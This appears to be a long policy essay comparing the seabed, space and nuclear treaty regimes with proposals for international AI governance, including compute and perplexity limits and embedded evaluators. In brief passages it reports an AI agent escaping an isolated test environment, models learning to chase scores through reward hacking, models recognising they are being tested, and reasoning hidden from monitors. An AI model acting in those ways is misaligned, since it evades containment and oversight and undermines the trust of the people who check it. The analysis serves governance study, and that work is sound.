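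The threat works best on a company that wants to keep the option of mining under either the ISA or the American system. Once a company has committed itself to the American system, losing its ISA contract would end its duties to the ISA without affecting its American licence. The ISA also cannot yet offer what such a company most wants, which is permission to mine under settled rules. China told the Council that agreeing on those rules was the best answer to unilateral mining. Environmental groups instead want a moratorium, which would protect the seabed from the ISA's contractors but not from a company with an American permit.

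The ISA has almost no power over the United States itself, which has no ISA vote or contract to lose and cannot be sued in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. American officials still attend the ISA's meetings as observers. In July they said they supported the development of its mining rules, and pointed out that NOAA had so far announced only that it had received complete applications.

Other governments have more influence over the companies and markets that an American-licensed mine would need. UNCLOS forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals from the Area acquired outside its rules. TMC's main offshore contractor, Allseas, is a Swiss-Dutch company, and both countries are members. A legal opinion commissioned by Greenpeace Netherlands concluded that the planned mining would be unlawful. Members could restrict such companies or refuse the metal, but they would have to act through their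 own laws and risk a dispute with the United States.

The Council can also ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion, an option members discussed in July 2026. An opinion would not bind the United States, but it could help other governments decide whether to treat metal from an American-licensed mine as lawfully acquired.

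## Proposals to apply these precedents to AI, 2004 to 2026

The International Seabed Authority can do little about countries that never joined it, and any effort to make AI serve all of humanity faces the same difficulty with governments and companies that prefer to stay out. Writers have proposed very different solutions since 2004, most of them borrowed from nuclear history rather than from space or seabed law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some treat that history as a model, while others treat it as a warning, especially the failure of the Baruch Plan.

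### A goal that rivals could share

The oldest of these proposals, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), involves no treaty. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes mostly agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this should not simply hand over box A. Agreement would not be decided by majority vote, since a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

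One of his reasons for including everyone was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's design. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Dennis can't usefully advise a builder to give the world to Dennis, because the builder will delete Dennis's name from any advice before reading it. Dennis therefore has to recommend a general policy, and no general policy favours him.

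Yudkowsky then imagines al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions and count everyone's wishes, including Muslims'. If the programmers follow their own advice, both sides build much the same AI, and neither has much to gain by finishing first. The 1967 ban on claiming the Moon had a similar appeal, because it protected whichever superpower arrived second.

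The argument gives cautious builders a reason to agree, but it doesn't restrain anyone else. Yudkowsky set aside the people who want to take over the world, asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and wrote, "I honestly don't know". A rival would also have to believe that the builders had chosen the shared goal. The only outside check he considered was a "Last Judge", a person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome, but the builders would appoint that person. His later restatement, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal, and no developer is in that position today.

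### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI included a benefit clause in its 2018 charter. The company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, "benefits all of humanity". In the charter, OpenAI also declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Beneficiaries can normally enforce a fiduciary duty in court, but humanity cannot sue. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for holding charities to their purposes.

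The charter's most specific promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is more definite than Article I of the Outer Space Treaty because it specifies something OpenAI would give up. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. There is no public sign that it has applied the promise, although Anthropic and Google now make models about as capable as its own.

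OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* pointed to two further safeguards, a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit. OpenAI ended the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) kept the mission but left out the promise to stop and assist. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote instead that he expected periods when the company would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further with our work". The old charter was still on OpenAI's website that August, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* made "AI in service of humanity" the company's first commitment. Governments did much the same with seabed law in 1994, when they kept the phrase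 about common heritage and dropped several of the duties that went with it.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a firmer kind of company promise, called the windfall clause. A developer would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1 percent of world output. A company that doubts it will ever earn that much gives up little by signing, but the contract would still bind it if its profits did grow that large.

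### The Outer Space Treaty as encouragement

*Lessons from history* (Harding 2020) makes the best-known case for using the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for AI. Harding, who worked for the AI company DeepMind and held a fellowship at Cambridge, argues mainly that people are too quick to call a global agreement on AI impossible, given that the superpowers agreed on space in the middle of the Cold War. She considers the treaty's brevity a strength, because its drafters settled what they could and so had a basic framework in place before anyone landed on the Moon. She also stresses political leadership, comparing Kennedy's with the British government's on embryo research and the Clinton administration's on internet domain names. She developed the argument in her 2024 book *AI Needs You*.

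The history supports Harding on speed and brevity, but less well on benefit. She writes that under the Outer Space Treaty the exploitation of space belonged to the world, not to any nation or company. But Goldberg told the Senate that the United States could decide for itself what to share, and four countries now let companies own what they mine in space. Harding also thinks the treaty fails to account for private firms, although Article VI makes governments responsible for them.

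Quartz reported Harding's argument and contrasted the treaty's firm ban on military bases with a statement by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI "should benefit people and the planet". The ban comes from Article IV, while the benefit clause in Article I is about as vague as the OECD's statement. An AI treaty on this model would therefore get most of its force from a list of forbidden acts. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that fixed rules would go out of date, so governments also need a body that can adjust them. Harding's essay offers no treaty text and leaves open who would check compliance.

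### An IAEA for AI

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. According to an excerpt in Cosmos, countries with advanced AI, such as the United States and China, would share some of the technology. In exchange, countries would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons, which select whom to attack without human intervention, and to guard against an AI that nobody could control.

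Unless the United States and China made the same promise as the recipients, the agency would be as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Molotov's objection to sharing reactors also applies, since a country could use a capable AI system for weapons as well as medicine.

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The proposal included inspections like the IAEA's but no sharing of benefits. The agency could inspect systems, demand audits, test for safety and restrict releases. It could find projects partly by tracking computing power and electricity use. Companies would adopt some of the rules voluntarily, followed by individual countries, and the agency would come later. Models below the threshold would need no licence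 or audit.

This agency would have stronger inspection powers than the real IAEA. The nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants the IAEA may visit, whereas the three wanted inspectors to start with the most advanced developers, including their own company. To slow AI development, they also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that everyone could agree to cap the yearly growth in capability. They did not propose a penalty for refusing.

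Some researchers have since developed versions of the merger. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single international laboratory, with the United States and China among its backers, as the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such projects and share the benefits equitably. This is close to the international ownership that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report recommended in 1946. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to it. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two countries would both do better by jointly backing the world's best laboratory than by racing.

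*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a milder version, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give members access to safe, advanced AI. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Countries could earn membership by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three main kinds of international agreement: stopping dangerous AI from spreading, verifying limits on its development everywhere, or giving one international body a monopoly. Only the first has a strong precedent. They find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. The space and seabed treaties fit this finding, because the superpowers gave up nuclear weapons in orbit and on the ocean floor while keeping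 land-based missiles and submarines. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible for AI.

### "Chips for Peace"

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers the fullest bargain. He names it after Eisenhower's speech, but it owes more to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home, using common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
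2. The countries that gain most from AI would help to spread its benefits, especially to poorer members.
3. They would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous models away from non-members.

Each commitment makes another easier to accept. A country without a leading AI company, such as Kenya, would adopt the safety standards and help enforce the export controls. In return, it could ask for cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. The United States would bear part of the cost but gain some assurance that no other country could lure its companies with lax rules or build a dangerous system outside the agreement.

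The bargain is backed by the threat of expulsion, which would cut a country off from chips and models. O'Keefe compares the chips to highly enriched uranium. He estimated that in 2024 the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company made the machines needed to print them.

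An international body would write the standards, and each government would put them into its own law. O'Keefe thinks governments would refuse to let that body regulate their companies directly. The body's experts would carry out inspections or evaluations, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services. The peer reviews would be modeled on those of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

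He admits that a country might join, collect its benefits and leave. India did something like this with its Canadian reactor. The form of sharing therefore matters, because a supplier can switch off remote access to a model but can't easily recover shipped chips or a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system).

The bargain has a harder problem with its strongest members, because nobody could credibly threaten to cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design. O'Keefe wants procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but suggests no penalty for ignoring those procedures. He also accepts that if China builds its own chip industry, the scheme will be much weaker unless China can join. China may not want to, since one of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's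 lead. The Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would do that.

The US government has already used this leverage without offering to share in return. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights that divided countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

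### Sharing the benefits

Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished three things countries could share: the inputs to AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and the money those systems earn. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites their suggestion that sharing may also appeal to leading countries that want more of the world market. If so, sharing could resemble the American reactor exports of the 1950s, which Washington arranged with buyers it chose.

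The same review treats sharing as a way to attract countries to a safety treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass audits, and a network of national safety institutes could order them to pause. One plan it discusses would also penalize countries that stayed out. To be certified for good regulation, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

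*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would ban the training of AI systems with more than a fixed amount of computing power. According to its preamble, advanced AI could benefit humanity "once there is greater certainty" that people can develop and govern it safely. This puts safety before sharing the benefits, whereas Eisenhower's programme spread reactors before inspectors were ready. The draft avoids that mistake, but poorer countries would have to wait for any benefit.

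Fewer proposals draw on the common heritage principle. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) refers to the human right to share in scientific progress and to the French jurist René Cassin's idea of science as a common heritage. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth argued in 2023 that AI companies train their models on a "digital commons" of public writing and data, and should give something back to it. Both arguments support a claim to some of the benefits. Neither would make existing models, which companies already own, the property of mankind, as UNCLOS did with the nodules.

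Some developers give up exclusive control voluntarily. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) covers AI systems that carry an open licence, follow the law, avoid harm by design and serve the UN's development goals. To qualify for the digital public good label, a developer has to consider the data, code and documentation as well as the model. People in the field still dispute how open each part must be. The label creates no duty for a company that keeps its models closed.

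### The United Nations and the proposed limits

In 2021, UNESCO's members endorsed AI for the benefit of humanity in a non-binding recommendation, described in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together. Neither can inspect developers or impose limits.

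On 21 September 2026 OpenAI called for an American-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). It also proposed international standards, following talks between the United States and China (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). On 23 September OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also appealed for global cooperation. President Trump said that the United States "rejects" global governance (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

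In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

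They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A lower score is better, so the limit would be a score that no company's model could go below without approval. Companies would have to use the same test text, because some writing is easier to predict.

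According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". But a limit on perplexity alone would be weak, because developers also improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and reward. This can add abilities without making the model better at predicting text, so a company could obey the limit and still build a much more capable system.

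Altman and Brockman were also less specific about enforcement than in 2023. The table compares their new proposal with the earlier ones.

| Proposal | Who would have duties | What they would share | Who would check | What a defector would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | An AI's builders | Influence over its goal | The builders, perhaps with a judge they appoint | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI | The benefits of AGI, and help for a careful rival | Mainly OpenAI | Mostly its reputation |
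| Harding, 2020 | Governments | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chesterman in Cosmos, 2021 | Governments | AI technology | A new agency | Presumably the shared technology |
| OpenAI's agency, 2023 | The most advanced developers | Nothing | A new agency | Not stated |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, 2023 | Governments | The benefits of a joint laboratory | Member governments | Presumably its share |
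| O'Keefe, 2024 | Governments | Access to AI, computing capacity, training or cash | Agency experts, other members and intelligence services | Chips, cloud computing and models |
| Altman and Brockman in Constantin, 2026 | AI companies | Nothing | Not stated | Not stated |

O'Keefe describes the heaviest penalty, but it would work best on countries that depend on others for chips. Altman and Brockman want to restrain the leading companies, which are harder to punish. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and it says it did so "at a real competitive cost". If nobody checked compliance with an agreement, the next company to pause would face the same disadvantage.

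## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A developer that pauses wants to know whether its rivals have paused too. Governments could check on their rivals in Antarctica, where a military base would have been easy to spot, but not in orbit, where nobody could see inside a satellite. The table compares AI in late 2026 with the four earlier cases on ease of checking and five other features. It describes each earlier case as it stood when governments settled the text.

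| Feature | Atomic energy, 1956 | Antarctica, 1959 | Space, 1967 | Deep seabed, 1982 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the time | Very high for weapons, uncertain for electricity | Slight | High for satellites, low for orbiting bombs | High in forecasts, none in practice | High and rising |
| Place or technology | Technology in use | Place | Place, reached by technology in use | Place | Technology in use |
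| Scarce physical input | Uranium and plutonium | None, though expeditions cost a lot | Large rockets | Mining equipment and capital | Advanced chips, up to a point |
| Can others see a breach? | At declared plants | Yes | Launches, but not what satellites carry | Probably, since mining ships work in the open | Data centres, but not what runs in them |
| Who had the capability | A few governments | Twelve governments | Mainly two governments | Companies and governments in a few countries | Private companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |
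| Can states share the benefit without the danger? | Medical isotopes yes, reactors only partly | Yes | Satellite data yes, rockets no | Yes | Remote access mostly, copies of models no |

### Places and technologies

Three of the four texts concern places. When the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and military bases out of Antarctica, they had none there to remove. Businesses, scientists and armed forces already use AI, so a general promise to restrict it would require them to give something up immediately. Even atomic energy was easier to restrict. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that between 1943 and 1951 only a few places had nuclear technology and its economic value was unclear.

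A limit on systems that nobody has built yet would be closer to the bans on Antarctic bases and orbiting bombs. Altman and Brockman propose such a limit, but outsiders rarely know what companies have already built. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that a model it used only internally had scored 186.3 on its index of general capability, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. If companies had agreed that month on a limit just above the public models, Anthropic would already have exceeded it.

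Nuclear rivals also had a natural stopping point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a single old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance, so a country that is slightly behind always gains something by catching up. The commentary allows one exception, a superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting lead, but the prospect of such a lead would make the race harder to stop.

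### Private owners and public copies

States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. Two of the four regimes already deal with companies, though, so this difference is less decisive than critics often suggest. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, and a seabed mining company needs a member state to sponsor it. An AI treaty could borrow either rule, but the rule would depend on governments being willing to enforce it, as the American seabed licences show.

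Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem because developers can't recall the weights once they publish them, and users can run or modify the models without asking anyone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail the leaders by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months.

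Both estimates leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the most capable systems is larger than estimated. Even so, an agreement among only the leading companies might work for just a few months before an outsider published a model as good as theirs were when they signed. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb and had to build its own.

Sharing money or remote access to a model, like sharing seabed royalties or satellite data, carries little danger to the giver. Sharing a copy of the weights is more like Canada supplying India with a reactor, which India used to make plutonium for a nuclear test. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, describes how the US government tried to stop the spread of encryption software through export controls and failed, partly because constitutional protections for speech made the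 legal basis doubtful. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

### What an AI inspector would count

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material against a fixed threshold, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The threshold works because the underlying physics hardly changes. A kilogram is also the same in every country, and plutonium that leaves one account should appear in another. An AI treaty would need to count something similar, and writers have suggested chips, training computation, model weights and measured capability.

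Chips are the most promising physical object to control. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms agreements, thinks inspectors could reduce the verification problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, recommend controlling chips because they are tangible and few companies make them. But they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

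AI Frontiers is more sceptical. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China and expects Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones. It also argues that better algorithms can replace some of the hardware.

Unlike uranium, a chip also isn't consumed when it is used. A company can use the same chip to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a dangerous model in the afternoon. An inspector would therefore need to know how many chips there were, how long they ran and what they were used for.

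**Training computation** combines these quantities. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in their frontier AI laws. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of this. A cluster of 10,000 chips would carry out 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 290 days. With 40,000 chips, it would take about 72 days.

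A cluster that size is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. But the threshold does not stay fixed. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June the company has recommended lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

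The imaginary cluster of 40,000 chips would reach that level in about a week. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month, which would be far too slow here, so inspectors would need continuous records from the machines. The lower threshold might also become outdated, which has not happened in any comparable way with plutonium. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a run of 10²⁵ operations would match today's run of 10²⁶ in a little over three years.

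McCandlish's disclosure worried people who had been counting on verification through hardware. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that some plans assume inspectors can watch every cluster big enough to matter, and that smaller, unwatched clusters might already be dangerous. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had spoken of "most" models, so the largest could still exceed 10²⁶.

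The disclosure weakens the case for a threshold on each training run more than the case for counting chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. But according to 机器之心, he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training. A register of all the advanced chips a developer holds would therefore still be a useful indication of what it could do.

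Nuclear-style bookkeeping would not detect the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Weights otherwise look like the natural counterpart of plutonium, since they are what a thief would want. Suppose a developer starts the year with one model and ships none, and a spy copies the only file containing it. The developer still has one model at the end of the year, so the amount unaccounted for is zero. Locks, access logs and limits on network traffic might catch the spy.

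**Measured capability** is the most direct candidate, because it concerns what people worry about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recommended perplexity as a starting point in November 2026 and published his company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of informing competitors. Perplexity is often reported as its logarithm, called "pretraining loss". It is attractive partly because a developer can measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins.

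Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the scores of four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of a composite index:

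| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89, they could not have trained GPT-4.5 but could have trained o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

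In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies, which would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a cap left them no other way to improve their models.

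Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could easily make their loss look worse. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a developer could change the last part of training, or train for a slightly different goal, and still sell an excellent product. To look worse on a broad test of capability, it would have to weaken the product or lie.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every real text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that had an innocent reason for changing its method.

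The figures also lack a common unit. OpenAI measured its models at around 0.9 on text from its own codebase. Anthropic's models score around 0.24 on Anthropic's own scale, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set.

A deeper problem is that the relationship between loss and capability does not seem to be stable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Analysis by METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where all three work, found no similar jump in the capability index, according to 机器之心.

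The third drawback is safety. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models that had entered the later stage of training together. The larger models misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

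This evidence is suggestive at best. Kaplan himself calls it preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that better pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

Larsen and colleagues object that under nearly every kind of limit, if companies keep discovering better methods but don't use them, the unused progress builds up. A company that leaves the agreement, or someone who steals the methods, can then catch up very quickly. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is a similar head start. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap because it would gain time and give companies a standard to improve.

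Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements, including the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems the better design, but it gives up the simplicity of a single measure like the kilogram. The closest AI equivalent of material accounting would be a register of chips and large training runs. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look, but they would need to test the models themselves to judge whether there was cause for concern, and they would have to revise those tests every few months.

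### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Someone has to be able to run such tests on unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a plan to embed outside evaluators with roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research done by AI and how computing power is divided between projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. Kaplan wants the evaluators to test the unreleased models most likely to speed up AI research.

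Evaluators with this access could detect things that satellites and customs officers cannot. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. From outside, a postponed training run looks the same as one going ahead in secret. An evaluator who can read the records of a company's computers could tell which was happening.

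In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants doubted that able people would want to inspect atomic plants, and thought that inspectors would need to know the work as well as the operators did. Both problems are smaller for testing unreleased AI models, because the work is more attractive and the people who do it are often researchers themselves.

But such evaluators can enter only if a company invites them. The closest nuclear parallel is the inspection of the handful of civilian plants that nuclear-weapon states volunteer. Antarctic observers, by contrast, work for rival governments and may enter any station without the host's consent. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company. Neither company's commitment covers laboratories in China.

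Giving a rival's inspectors the same access would be much harder than it was in Antarctica, where there was little to hide. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. An evaluator who understands a leading laboratory well enough to certify its restraint will also have learned how to build its models.

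A treaty could reduce the problem by choosing limits that inspectors can verify without seeing everything. Alan Hickey drew this lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in another work Hatz reviews. He recommends making permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart before governments write rules about them.

### What people take from the Baruch Plan

Writers on AI discuss the failure of 1946 more often than any success, and they draw different lessons from it. Zaidi and Dafoe, who offer the most detailed reading, emphasise how far the idea of international control got. Proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official policy, with support from officials who thought mainly in terms of national power. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that this support was fragile and sometimes cynical. People backed international control for different reasons, and policy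 came more from domestic politics and poor information than from any grand strategy.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme before Baruch presented the plan, which fits this view. This limits what we can learn from the failure about the plan's wording, since a fairer draft might well have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that the episode is a single observation, in which one different shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying the many decisions within it instead of treating the result as proof that international control is impossible.

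RAND researchers Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) stress fairness, concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this reading, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

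Vermeer draws a lesson from American policy in the same years. President Truman thought of Americans as "trustees of this new force", and the McMahon Act put that belief into law. Americans kept hoping for a monopoly after it had become unrealistic, and Vermeer thinks sole ownership of frontier AI could prove just as unrealistic. Raschka's figures support this view, at least for public models, because the leading Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind.

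A small lead removes part of the Soviet complaint, since there is no permanent advantage to freeze. But it also leaves the leader with less to offer than the United States had in 1946, when it could propose to give up the only atomic bombs in the world.

Campaigners and bloggers have reached more general conclusions. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls for AI agreements designed to make giving it up easier. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that an agency with partial, targeted powers may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The IAEA is good evidence for this, but it was possible partly because it required so little of the nuclear powers. A partial AI agency might win consent in the same way and leave the most dangerous work outside its powers.

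The lesson about secrecy may be the most practical. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can damage governments' own deliberations as well as the trust that cooperation requires. Her review also covers Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which shows that secrecy failed there because Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos. Ord warns AI developers against assuming that nobody else is close to building a powerful system and leaving safety research until just before they build one themselves. By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic did something useful when they published their loss figures, whatever the merits of a cap, because each gave its rivals information it had previously guarded and made its own progress harder to misjudge.

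### The critics and Hatz's reply

The critics mainly argue that nuclear comparisons lead governments to build the wrong institutions. An AI Frontiers commentary describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no equivalent. It also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, so a nuclear framework focuses too much on military uses. Hatz cites other critics who say that experts disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the bomb's danger was obvious to everyone after Hiroshima.

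AI Frontiers would rather build on institutions that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and UNCLOS. This is sensible for most uses of AI, such as medical devices or bank loans, but it is a weaker answer to the race between leading developers. The telecommunication union has mostly served whoever applied first, and UNCLOS has not stopped the United States from preparing to license seabed mining on its own.

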